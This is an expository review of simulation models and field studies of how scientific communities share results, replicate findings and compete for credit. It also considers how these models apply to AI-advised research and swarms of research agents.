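The result for large communities depends on how the simulations choose the scientists' starting beliefs, so it may not apply to research swarms, even those with thousands of agents. Each simulated scientist gets her own random number, so in a group of ten the chance that nobody begins with the better option is one in 1,024. If ten copies of a language model all began with the same random belief, the chance would be one in two. Adding more copies or changing the network wouldn't lower it, because if no copy began with the better option, none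 would have any results to share. How much the copies' starting beliefs differ therefore matters at least as much as who reads whose results.

Changing the structure of the model can also remove the effect. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) objected in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* that Zollman's scientists accept whatever evidence arrives, whereas real scientists look for answers to objections. In their simulation, each theory is a branching tree of hypotheses that scientists explore one by one. When they discover that a hypothesis in one theory conflicts with one in another, they search their own theory for a reply. Every few rounds they compare how many hypotheses each theory can defend, and switch if theirs has fallen too far behind. Reading a colleague's results takes time away from research.

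In these simulations, groups that shared more were about as successful as groups that shared less, and sometimes faster. Groups that shared nothing with outsiders generally did worst. However, Borg and colleagues ran each setting only 100 times and counted a run as a success if no rival theory had more supporters than the best one. A community that is still split can pass this test, so the test heavily penalizes only premature convergence on the wrong theory. Zollman now draws a more cautious conclusion than in 2007, writing in a handbook chapter (Zollman 2025) that no simple relationship exists between a network's structure and what its members come to believe, because so much depends on the learning problem.

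### Keeping alternatives alive without secrecy

The finding that has held up best under these changes is that communities need to test alternatives for a while before they agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that many apparently unrelated ways to improve group decisions work by prolonging this period. Its examples include people's reluctance to change what they are doing, errors in passing on information, and sparse networks.

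Some mechanisms that work in simulations would be bad policy. In variants of Zollman's model, a mild tendency to ignore unwelcome evidence makes communities more reliable, as does moderate distrust between two groups. When a dominant group ignores a marginalized group's results, the dominant group tests the options for longer, and the marginalized group learns more because it hears everyone's results. Companies benefit in the same way when they read public research but keep their own results secret. These findings don't justify bad reasoning or injustice, and stronger bias or distrust can split a community permanently.

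A more practical method is to pay some people to keep testing the alternatives. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight scientists usually choose the option with the best record but occasionally try the other one. When they tried it 5% of the time, the ring did better than the complete network. At 35%, the complete network did better, because the other option got enough testing anyway and everyone benefited from hearing the results. But each scientist would rather leave this exploring to someone else. A funding agency can correct for that by giving most of its money to the leading approach and reserving the rest for others. If reviewers disagree about which other approaches to fund, the agency can hold a lottery among the competent proposals, with better odds for the more promising ones.

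Human communities face other obstacles to such arrangements besides career risk. A laboratory may own equipment that suits only one approach, and doctors can't ethically give patients a treatment they believe is worse.

Another option is to separate groups temporarily. The four teams that turned the Event Horizon Telescope's data into images of a black hole worked in isolation before comparing their results, so a mistake in one team's method could not influence the others. The operator of a swarm could do the same by closing the shared message board until every group had finished its first round of experiments.

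### Landscapes, followers and mavericks

The scientists in Zollman's model choose between two options they already know about. But much of research consists of finding new options, and one discovery often leads to related ones. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) captures this by representing a research topic as a landscape. Each point on a grid is an approach in Weisberg's narrow sense, and similar approaches are close together. The height of a point is the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. The landscape has two hills on a plain where there is nothing to find.

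In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists move across a landscape of possible approaches according to one of three rules. Loners ignore what others have done. Followers move to the best approach that someone nearby has already used. Mavericks avoid approaches that others have used. Weisberg and Muldoon found that communities of followers did worse than communities of loners, and that mavericks "vastly outperform" followers. Adding some mavericks to a community of followers made the followers more productive, and they concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

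Followers perform poorly partly because of how the model is scored. Weisberg and Muldoon's main measure was the share of valuable approaches that at least one scientist had used. The first scientist to visit an approach always measures its height correctly, so a second visit adds nothing. A replication would be a second visit, so all checking is wasted effort in the model. Followers would be more useful if first visitors sometimes made mistakes or missed part of what there was to find.

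The argument for mixing followers and mavericks also has a gap, because communities of only mavericks did best in the simulations. Weisberg and Muldoon suggested that a mixture might be better value because mavericks might be more expensive, but they did not model the cost. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors behind the earlier conclusions and argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the labor benefits knowledge. They also showed that seeking novelty is not always the best way to search. They then extended the model to more complex landscapes, where they doubted that learning from others helps much.

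In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) blamed implausible assumptions for the failure to find a benefit. Scientists rarely want to repeat exactly what a colleague has done, so Thoma replaced followers with "extractors", who look for something new as close as possible to the best discovery they know of. "Explorers" go uphill until they come across other people's work, then move to the unused approach farthest from it. A 2013 draft, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, reports simulations of 40 scientists on a 101-by-101 grid of approaches, with 50 runs for each mixture of the two types.

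The results depended on how far scientists could see and move. When they could take only one step at a time, a community of explorers did best for most of the search. After 150 rounds it had found 67% of everything of value, against 60% for an equal mixture and 30% for extractors alone. In the mixture, the explorers' trails blocked the extractors, who could not step over ground that someone had already covered. When scientists could see and move up to ten steps, a mixture was clearly better, because the explorers located the hills and the extractors then searched them. After 150 rounds, a community with 40% explorers had found 93%, extractors alone 85%, and explorers alone 58%.

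In the ten-step simulations, however, extractors also made more valuable discoveries per move than explorers did. Scientists who wanted important results would therefore choose to be extractors, so the best mixture would not arise by itself. Thoma suggests that science solves this problem by rewarding novelty with extra prestige and grants, even when the result is no more important than others.

Every community did worse when scientists could see and reach the entire landscape. After 300 rounds the best mixture had found only 79% of the value, whereas nearly every community with a range of ten had found almost all of it. All the extractors went to the best discovery anywhere, usually on the higher hill, and neglected the other hill. This is worrying for research agents, which may be able to read everything and switch methods almost effortlessly. But part of the decline came from the explorers,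 whose rule for the whole landscape amounted to jumping at random once the search was under way. Explorers with the same range and a better rule might do much better.

As in Zollman's model, the difficulty of the problem matters. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) extended Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model and found that varied search strategies and learning from other scientists helped only when the problems were hard enough.

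### What happens when everyone takes advice from AI

A landscape with two smooth hills is easy to search, since a scientist who keeps walking uphill reaches an important peak. But many problems have many peaks, most of them low. Modelers often represent these with an NK landscape, a tool from theoretical biology. N is the number of yes-or-no decisions that make up a research strategy, such as whether to use a certain screening method or animal model. K is the number of other decisions that affect how much each decision contributes to the strategy's value. If K is zero, a team can find the best strategy by settling each decision separately, but if K is high, changing one decision alters the value of many others.

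Suppose a team looking for a drug gets a score of 0.6 with its current screening method and animal model. Changing only the screening method would lower the score to 0.4, and changing only the animal model would lower it to 0.5, but changing both would raise it to 1. A team that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay stuck at 0.6, a local peak.

Teams can get off a local peak by copying someone on a higher one, but if all of them copy, they end up on the same peak. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this and found a trade-off much like Zollman's. Well-connected communities improved quickly, while less connected ones took longer but tended to find better solutions. The trade-off in their simulation comes from the loss of other starting points rather than from misleading data, since agents measure each strategy's score perfectly.

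*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) reproduced this trade-off and then added a source of AI advice. The study tested a warning from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett that AI tools could lead scientists to use the same few methods while believing they are exploring widely.

Each simulated community has 100 agents, which represent research teams, and each strategy consists of 20 decisions, which allows about a million strategies. AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyze data or predict a chemical's properties, but not on the other ten, which might include how to recruit patients. Each team has the expertise to explore only 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 decisions by itself. In each round, a team has a 10% or 20% chance of looking at its most successful neighbor and copying the whole strategy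 if that would be an improvement. Otherwise it either asks the AI or changes one of its own decisions at random, and again keeps only improvements. The use rate, which is the share of these remaining rounds that teams spend asking the AI, ranged from 12.5% to 87.5%. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared it with an otherwise identical community without AI.

They also varied modularity, which is how cleanly the problem splits into the part AI can advise on and the part it can't. In their main simulations K is 9, so the value of each decision depends on ten decisions, including itself. At a modularity of 1, all ten are in the same half of the problem. At 0.6, four of the ten are in the other half, so the best way to analyze the data depends heavily on how the team recruits patients.

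The simplest kind of advice is the same for every team. The AI finds the most successful team in the community and recommends that team's ten computational decisions, regardless of the asking team's other ten decisions. This is no more intelligent than copying half of the winning entry from a leaderboard, and it shouldn't be taken as a model of how a language model reasons.

Uniform advice improved the final result only when modularity was at least about 0.8, and mainly when teams used it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or below, it made almost no difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety by counting the decisions on which the average pair of teams differed in each round and summing these counts over the search. Uniform advice reduced this total by 25% on average. The total depends on both how much teams differ and for how long, so a community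 that quickly agrees on an excellent strategy also scores low. This is roughly what happened on the most modular problems, where variety fell a lot and results improved.

An evaluation that stopped after a few rounds could be misleading. In the first tenth of the rounds, communities with uniform advice were well ahead of those without it, whether each team could explore 5 of the 20 decisions or 15. With 5, they kept a small part of this lead to the end. With 15, they often finished behind, because they would have found better strategies themselves if they hadn't agreed so soon.

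Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways uniform advice did harm. When the advice was good, everyone took it and the community converged prematurely. When it didn't fit a team's other decisions, the team rejected it but wasted a round it could have spent exploring. This second problem explains why variety fell even where few teams followed the advice.

They then tried two remedies. With randomized advice, teams are recommended the computational decisions of a team picked at random from the top 10%, instead of always those of the best team. With personalized advice, each team learns the one computational decision, out of ten, that it should change to improve its strategy the most.

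| Advice | Problem splits cleanly | Halves depend on each other | Variety during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps at low to moderate use | No help; harmful at heavy use | Falls by about 25% on average over all settings |
| Randomized | Helps, even at heavy use | No help; harmful at heavy use | Falls |
| Personalized | Helps, but less than elsewhere | Helps substantially | Similar or slightly higher at low use |

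Randomizing the AI's recommendations prevents everyone from copying the same team, but it doesn't make the recommendations more likely to fit a team's circumstances. On fully modular problems, where fit doesn't matter, randomized advice was slightly better than personalized advice. On these problems, the personalized version always recommends the single best change, which can lead a team up the nearest low peak. A version that recommended the best pair of changes did better. Results also improved when teams spent more of their own exploration on decisions the AI couldn't help with.

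Fazelpour and colleagues wanted to know whether personalized advice did well because it was personal or because it changed only one decision at a time. They tested advice that, like uniform advice, copied all ten computational decisions from another team, but used the team whose decisions would work best for the recipient. This advice also did much better than uniform advice, so they concluded that the benefit comes from fitting the advice to its recipient.

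That conclusion is probably right about the simulation, but the simulation gives both kinds of personalized advice a large advantage. Finding the best single change requires knowing the exact effects of ten possible changes, while a team exploring by itself tests one per round. Finding the best team to copy requires knowing how 99 combinations that may never have existed would perform. Personalized advice is therefore like many perfectly accurate experiments that use up none of the team's rounds. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that this is highly idealized, and report that an AI that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse. An AI whose errors all leaned toward what the literature already favors would be a harder test.

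Bad advice also does less harm in the simulation than in a laboratory. Teams see at once whether a recommendation would improve their strategy, so a bad one wastes at most one round. Real researchers often ask for help because they can't judge the answer, and may build on a bad recommendation for years. The simulation therefore overstates the benefits of AI advice. The teams also don't compete for credit, so a strategy's popularity gives them no reason to avoid it, and the simulation may exaggerate how uniform communities become.

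### The missing numbers

Nobody knows which settings of these models correspond to a real scientific field. Zollman's result depends on how close the two options are, which scientists can measure only after testing both thoroughly. Thoma's depends on how many steps away a scientist can see, which has no meaning until someone decides how big a step is. Thoma suggests that a round might last a month, which would make 300 rounds the 25-year life of a specialty, and argues from this that scientists must see more than one step away. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether they can see three steps away or ten. Rosenstock and colleagues called the match between models and the world "loose at best" and became less confident that networks matter much in real communities, although they cited a few experiments with human volunteers that give some support to Zollman's result.

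Fazelpour and colleagues point out that a problem's modularity, or how separable its parts are, depends partly on standards, protocols and divisions between disciplines. For example, if a field agreed on a common format for patient data, its methods of analysis could depend less on how each hospital recruits.

The operator of a swarm chooses some of the settings, including the number of agents, which results each one can read, and how often it may consult a leaderboard. The operator has to measure others, most importantly how much the agents' first choices differ and how readily they give up after a bad result. These simulations also assume that results are reported accurately. A scientist in Zollman's model may get misleading results by chance, but she never miscounts patients, hides a failed trial or makes up a cure, and no choice of network can correct for agents that do such things.

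## Models of replication and peer review

Honest and careful scientists still publish false results, because experiments sometimes support a false hypothesis by chance. How well replication and peer review catch these errors depends on whether the checkers would make the same mistakes as the authors, and on whether anyone gains by checking.

### What a replication adds

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time (the power) and report an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none (the false-positive rate). The scientists get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so a positive result is true with probability 80/125, or 0.64. A second laboratory then repeats the 125 studies that had positive results, using new samples and the same error rates. It confirms 64 of the true findings and about 2 of the false ones,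 so a confirmed finding is true with probability 0.97.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 0.8/0.05, or 16, which raises them from 1:9 to 16:9 after the first result and 256:9 after the second. If the replication fails instead, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.95, which lowers the probability from 0.64 to 0.27. A failed replication therefore falls well short of refuting a finding, since 16 of the 59 findings that fail are true.

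Only 53% of findings replicate in this example, although nobody has cheated or been careless. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) cites a replication rate of about 39% for psychology, which is less surprising if the expected rate is 53% rather than 100%. Real studies may also have much less power than the example assumes. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath 2016) reports an average power of 0.24 for small effects, based on 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioral sciences, with no improvement over about fifty years. At that power, a positive result in the example is true with probability 0.35, and a successful replication with the same power raises this only to 0.72.

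These calculations assume that the second study makes its errors independently of the first. If both laboratories use the same faulty instrument, the second may repeat whatever the first found. All 125 findings then pass, and the probability stays at 0.64. If the shared fault produced only half of the false positives, a successful replication raises the probability to 0.73. Romero mentions faulty instruments as one reason scientists shouldn't be convinced when a colleague replicates her own work.

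### Checkers who share mistakes

Correlated errors also limit what a community gains from adding checkers. Suppose n reviewers each score a paper, every score has the same error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average score is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average score of m independent reviewers has variance σ²/m, so n correlated reviewers give the same variance as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

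If the correlation between reviewers' errors is r = 0.3, ten reviewers are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred or even a thousand are equivalent to only 3.3, because the number can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.1, a hundred reviewers are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones. An operator who already has ten similar agents checking a result would therefore gain more from adding a different kind of checker than from adding another thousand of the same kind.

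The formula applies to the variance of a simple average and assumes equal variances and equal correlations. It leaves out any bias shared by all the reviewers, which averaging can't remove. It also doesn't give the probability that at least one reviewer spots a flaw. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in ten and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss a given flaw with probability 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, compared with 0.01 if their misses were independent.

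For larger groups, the share of flaws that escape review depends on why reviewers' errors are correlated. If all reviewers react identically to 30% of flaws and independently to the rest, 3% of flaws escape however many people read the paper. But if the correlation arises because some flaws are harder to see than others, extra reviewers keep finding more flaws.

### Why scientists seldom replicate

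Strevens's defense of the priority rule assumes that the first discovery contributes everything and the second nothing. Romero objects that this can only be true if the first finding is replicable, and that the rule does little to ensure that it is. A scientist establishes priority by publishing in a peer-reviewed journal, but reviewers don't repeat the experiments. They can judge whether the methods are sound enough that a replication should work, which Romero calls hypothetical replicability, but no one can find out whether it does without repeating the experiment.

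Romero's main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which seemed to show that people remember words better if they practice them after the memory test. Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Critics suspected selective reporting, partly because all the results were close to the threshold for statistical significance, but they couldn't confirm it from the paper. A team from three laboratories then tried to replicate the effect and failed. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it did not accept direct replications, and a second journal rejected it for the same reason. The first journal later published another failed replication, which also combined the results of earlier attempts.

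A scientist who wants credit has little reason to replicate other people's work. If the replication succeeds, the result isn't new. Kitcher thought that a failed replication of a famous scientist's result would bring large rewards, but Romero replies that such failures are hard to publish, because standard statistical methods treat a negative result as inconclusive. The replicator has to argue that the effect doesn't exist, and statisticians disagree about how to do that.

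### The incentive to publish too soon

Credit can also make the original work less reliable. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, models a scientist who decides how sure to be of a result before she publishes it. Let p be her probability that the result will hold up, and λ(p) the number of studies she can finish per year at that standard. As p rises, λ falls faster and faster, and it reaches zero at p = 1, because nobody can ever be certain. Reviewers accept accurate papers with probability β and erroneous ones with probability α. If these papers earn credit of c₁ and c₂ respectively, her expected credit per year is

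C(p) = [βc₁p + αc₂(1 − p)]λ(p).

The value of her work to society has the same form, with social values in place of credit. Heesen assumes that accurate papers earn as much credit as they are worth to society, but that erroneous papers earn more, since they mislead other people but still get cited. The standard that maximizes credit is therefore never higher than the one that is best for society, and it is normally lower.

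For example, take λ(p) = 1 − p², and suppose reviewers accept 80% of accurate papers and 40% of erroneous ones. A published accurate paper earns one unit of credit and is worth one unit to society, while a published erroneous paper earns half a unit of credit and does half a unit of harm. The scientist gets the most credit by publishing at p = 0.48, but society would do best if she waited until p = 0.65. At p = 0.48, she finishes a third more studies than she would at p = 0.65, 35% of her published papers are wrong instead of 21%, and society gets 18% less value from her work.

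Society's best standard is also below 1, so even a scientist who cared only about the public good should accept some errors in return for speed. The conflict between credit and social value comes from the erroneous papers that reviewers accept. If reviewers accepted none, both standards in the example would be 0.58.

In Heesen's model, scientists have an incentive to rush even without selective publication or misuse of statistics, so ending those practices wouldn't remove it. Stricter reviewers would let in fewer errors but might reject more good papers. A limit on papers per scientist would have to differ for people who work at different speeds. Hiring committees could pay more attention to refuted results, but Heesen doubts that any modest change would fully solve the problem.

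The model's definition of accuracy probably makes it too optimistic. A result counts as accurate if it holds up in the scientific community, even if nobody tries to reproduce it. In a field with few replications, the model therefore assigns full social value to many false results.

### How standards fall without anyone lowering them

Heesen's scientist chooses her standard with credit in mind. In the simulation by Smaldino and McElreath, standards fall even though all the scientists are honest and none of them responds to incentives. It contains 100 laboratories that differ in effort, which represents the rigor of their methods on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Power stays at 80%, 10% of new hypotheses are true, and laboratories can publish new results only if they are positive. The simulation's formulas give these figures for a laboratory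 that tests only new hypotheses for 100 rounds:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies | Positive results | True positive results | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62 | 8 | 5 | 64% |
| 15 | 20% | 76 | 20 | 6 | 31% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 8 | 12% |

The least careful laboratory publishes more than eight times as much as the most careful one. It even makes more true discoveries, because it tests more hypotheses, but it publishes them alongside 60 false ones.

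In each round, one laboratory closes, usually an old one. The simulation then picks ten laboratories at random. The one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. All laboratories started with an effort of 75, and average effort fell close to the minimum over a million rounds.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model on terms that favored it. Every replication was publishable and earned half as much credit as a new finding, and an author whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times the credit it had earned. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Requiring half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but did not stop it.

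Smaldino and McElreath explain this with a simpler version of their model in which laboratories make either high or low effort. With enough replication, the high-effort laboratories earned more on average. But the top earners were low-effort laboratories that had escaped detection by luck, and it is the top earners' methods that spread.

The simulation may understate the effect of replication because replicators choose at random from up to a million recent results. The 100 laboratories need at least 10,000 rounds to publish that many, but a laboratory lasts only about 100 rounds. Once the literature is full, roughly 99% of replications must therefore test the work of laboratories that have already closed and can't be penalized. Prompt checks of new results would be a much stronger deterrent.

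The replicators also become careless. When a laboratory with an effort of 1 confirms a finding from another such laboratory, the probability that the finding is true rises only from 12% to 14%. So the simulation supports only the conclusion that replication won't protect standards if it comes late and the people who do it face the same pressures.

### Paying people to check

*Novelty vs. Replicability* calls for institutions that divide the labor between discovering and testing, and warns that scientists who want credit may be unsuited to testing. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) argues that nobody in the affected fields is responsible for replication or rewarded for it, and proposes a reward system to change this.

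It is hard to decide what to pay checkers for. If they earned a fee for each replication, the careless ones would earn the most, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. A bonus for each overturned finding would be worse, because checkers could easily get failures by running weak studies. At 24% power, 76% of true findings fail to replicate. Paying checkers a salary and occasionally giving them findings whose truth is already known, to measure how often they are right, could avoid both problems.

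### Whether review should come before publication

Nearly every paper goes through peer review. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021) argues that journals should stop using it to decide what gets published. Authors would post papers in a public archive whenever they thought them ready. Reviews would come afterward, and journals would select the best posted papers. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this.

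Heesen and Bright expect results to spread faster and scientists to spend their time on the papers they consider worth reading. Libraries would save money, since an archive costs about $10 per paper to maintain and a journal article costs thousands of pounds to publish. A scientist's reputation would depend less on two or three reviewers and more on how her whole field eventually used her work. Heesen and Bright also cite evidence that many women expect biased reviewers and so spend extra time polishing their papers.

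Heesen and Bright think little would be lost by abolishing peer review, because reviewers often disagree and rarely detect fraud. They are less certain about how abolition would affect journalists and policymakers, who use peer review as a sign that experts have approved a paper, and about whether readers would pay even more attention to scientists who are already famous. Heesen and Bright conclude that, on present evidence, every effect of abolition is good or neutral. But they count effects with too little evidence as neutral, so an unmeasured harm could still be larger than the measured benefits.

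Heesen's model of rushed publication shows one possible harm of publishing every paper. In the numerical example, reviewers accept erroneous papers half as often as accurate ones. Without this screening, the scientist would lower her standard from 0.48 to 0.33, unless readers gave erroneous papers only half as much credit as before. Readers might discriminate as well as the reviewers did, but Heesen notes that scientists often keep citing refuted papers as if they were accurate.

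*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) replies that Heesen and Bright ignore the cost of changing systems, some ways the present system avoids bias, and the disadvantages of having many more papers. Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* dismisses the worry about more papers, arguing that scientists already ignore huge numbers of bad ones and that progress depends on how many good ones there are. This argument is persuasive for obviously bad papers, but less so for false results that look like true ones. By this reasoning, the least careful laboratory in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is the best because it makes eight true discoveries instead of five, but someone would have to check 68 results to find those eight.

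Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, argue that open review would sort papers better than journals do, because it would attract more reviewers per paper on average and larger groups tend to judge better. This benefit shrinks as reviewers' errors become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and thirty are equivalent to only 3.1.

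Larger groups can even do worse if most reviewers share a prejudice. Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, models established scientists who favor work that agrees with their own, and finds that a revolutionary idea's chance of publication approaches zero as the group of reviewers grows. For example, if each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of supporting such a paper and the majority decides, it has a 35% chance with three reviewers and about a 2% chance with 101. Unpopular ideas have a better chance with small panels because a small panel's vote is more likely to differ from the prevailing view. Muller's objection applies less to Heesen and Bright's system, in which the paper is already public before anyone votes, though a low rating might still mean that few people read it.

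Journals have a similar bias now. In *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, Heesen and Romeijn note that editors tend to favor the more prominent research programs, perhaps without realizing it, and argue that a systematic bias toward one program is bad for science.

### Reviewing proposals and reviewing results

Funders review research before it happens, and journals usually review it afterward. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) show in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* that this difference in timing affects which projects scientists choose. They assume that scientists value a study by how much it changes people's beliefs.

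Suppose an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars. 70% of the relevant researchers are almost certain there isn't, and 30% are almost certain there is. The result is worth 1 to anyone who has to change her mind and 0 to everyone else. A researcher who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70% of her colleagues, so the experiment is worth 0.7 to her as a publication. It is worth 0.3 to a researcher in the majority.

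If she needs a grant first, the reviewers' expectations matter instead of hers. Reviewers who consider only what they would learn value the experiment at zero, because each already feels sure of the answer. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, its average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Reviewing results gives the strongest incentive to researchers who disagree with the majority, which helps keep unpopular approaches alive. This incentive is limited because a community that is nearly certain will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. Reviewing proposals removes the dissenters' advantage, and Gross and Bergstrom infer that Registered Reports may remove it too. In this format, a journal accepts a study based on its design before anyone knows the results. This is meant to stop authors from reporting only what worked, but it might also favor safer questions.

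In an experiment with mock evaluations of grant proposals, Gallo and Schmaling (2022, *Peer review*) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. The reviewers in Gross and Bergstrom's model don't expect to be surprised, but they don't dislike risk, so this finding supports the model's conclusion more than its explanation.

If journals valued papers by how much they change beliefs, they should welcome replications. Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example measures a change in belief as the squared change in probability. By this measure, a test of a new hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true has an expected value of 0.042, given 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A replication of a positive result has an expected value of 0.120, nearly three times as much. The journals that turned away the replication of Bem's work must therefore have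 valued novelty for its own sake.

### When exploration makes checking harder

Competition for credit can lead scientists to test neglected hypotheses, which are often neglected because they are unlikely to be true. Suppose that only 1% of these hypotheses are true, compared with 10% of ordinary ones. A positive result from a careful study is then true with probability 0.14. One successful independent replication raises this to 0.72, and a second raises it to 0.98, about the same as for an ordinary finding after one replication. So as competition for credit spreads scientists across more approaches, their results need more checking, but fewer people are able to check each approach.

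Punishing scientists whose findings fail to replicate would discourage this exploration, because an employer who counted only failures could not distinguish a careful laboratory testing unlikely hypotheses from a careless one testing ordinary hypotheses. About 85% of the careful laboratory's positive results would fail a careful replication, compared with 86% for the least careful laboratory in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

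In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) find the same problem with projects that produce nothing publishable. Such a failure may mean that a scientist took a risk or that she didn't work hard, so rewards that encourage effort also discourage risk. A planner could overcome this with very large rewards for major discoveries, but scientists' livelihoods would then depend so much on luck that they would be worse off and would not choose such a system for themselves.

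This argument assumes that the people who hand out rewards can't observe effort or risk directly. The operator of a swarm of AI agents can read a complete log of what each agent did, so they could reward careful work on a risky project even when the project fails, provided that whoever reads the logs can recognize careful work.

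## Field studies of competition for credit and the spread of research

The credit models make testable assumptions about, for example, how much a runner-up loses and whether scientists move toward neglected work. Economists and sociologists have tested some of them using large databases of papers, mostly in the life sciences, where the records are unusually good.

### What it costs to come second

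Measuring the effect of losing a race requires finding teams that did the same work at the same time, including losers who never published. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found such teams in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure there before publication, and the archive keeps it private until roughly the day the paper appears, usually two to six months after the deposit. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, they must have worked independently. The team whose structure comes out first wins, and biologists say the other was scooped. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

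Hill and Stein found that scooped scientists still got much of the credit, whereas Strevens had modeled the priority rule as giving the winner everything. Scooped scientists were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the loser got 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared. Scooped papers were nearly 20% less likely to reach a top-ten journal, and the gap was only 4% once Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. The effect on careers was more serious. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

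These estimates are fairly credible because the races were hard to predict, with low-ranked teams sometimes beating high-ranked ones. Their main weakness is that they come from one field. A protein has one right shape, so a second paper mostly confirms the first, and the penalty could be different in fields where two teams rarely reach identical results. The races also include only teams that had already finished. Teams that were scooped earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, took 1.4 years longer to deposit. Losing also pushed them somewhat away from the winner's topic, as they tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does.

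Fame also affected who got the credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Well-connected scientists had a similar advantage in Rubin and Schneider's simulated communities.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who greatly overestimated the danger of being scooped. They put the chance of it happening between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations. Scientists choose projects based on their beliefs about these risks, so they may behave as if credit were closer to winner-take-all than it is.

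### Rushing to be first

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same archive to study how this fear affects the research. In their model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a project, knowing that any delay gives a rival more time to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects the most and do them least well.

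Structural biology is a good place to test the effects of competition because its archive has standard measures of quality. These include a structure's resolution and how well it matches the data, as Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Hill and Stein found that proteins with more scientific potential drew more competition, and that teams finished their structures faster and at lower quality. Teams deposited structures of the most competitive proteins two months sooner, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business-school magazine.

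Teams didn't take longer over important proteins, which suggests that the lower quality of these structures wasn't simply due to the proteins being harder to work on. Hill and Stein also looked at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publication and priority. Among them, potential was less strongly related to speed and quality, as one would expect if competition was causing the rush. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the low-quality structures deposited since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

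The study supports Heesen's claim that honest scientists publish too soon, and in its data they do so most where competition is strongest. It doesn't establish that racing produces more errors of the kind a replication would catch, because a blurry structure can still be correct. Extra people on a popular approach add little in Kitcher's model, and in structural biology they also seem to make their rivals' work worse.

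### Safe choices in biomedical research

Measuring whether scientists in general crowd onto familiar topics is harder, because it requires defining topics across millions of papers. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), did this by treating biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, with a link between any two that appear in the same paper. They worked out how scientists had been choosing which molecules to study together, then simulated thousands of other strategies. They considered a strategy more efficient if it needed fewer experiments to uncover a given share of the network.

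*Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (UChicago Medicine, 2015), published by the researchers' university, reports that scientists mostly studied important, well-known molecules and their neighbors. They became more conservative as a field aged, while the efficient strategies became riskier. In a young field, many of the links around a central molecule are still unknown, so cautious experiments often succeed. Once most of those links have been found, scientists have to look further away. Publishing failed experiments would also speed up discovery, because other scientists wouldn't repeat them.

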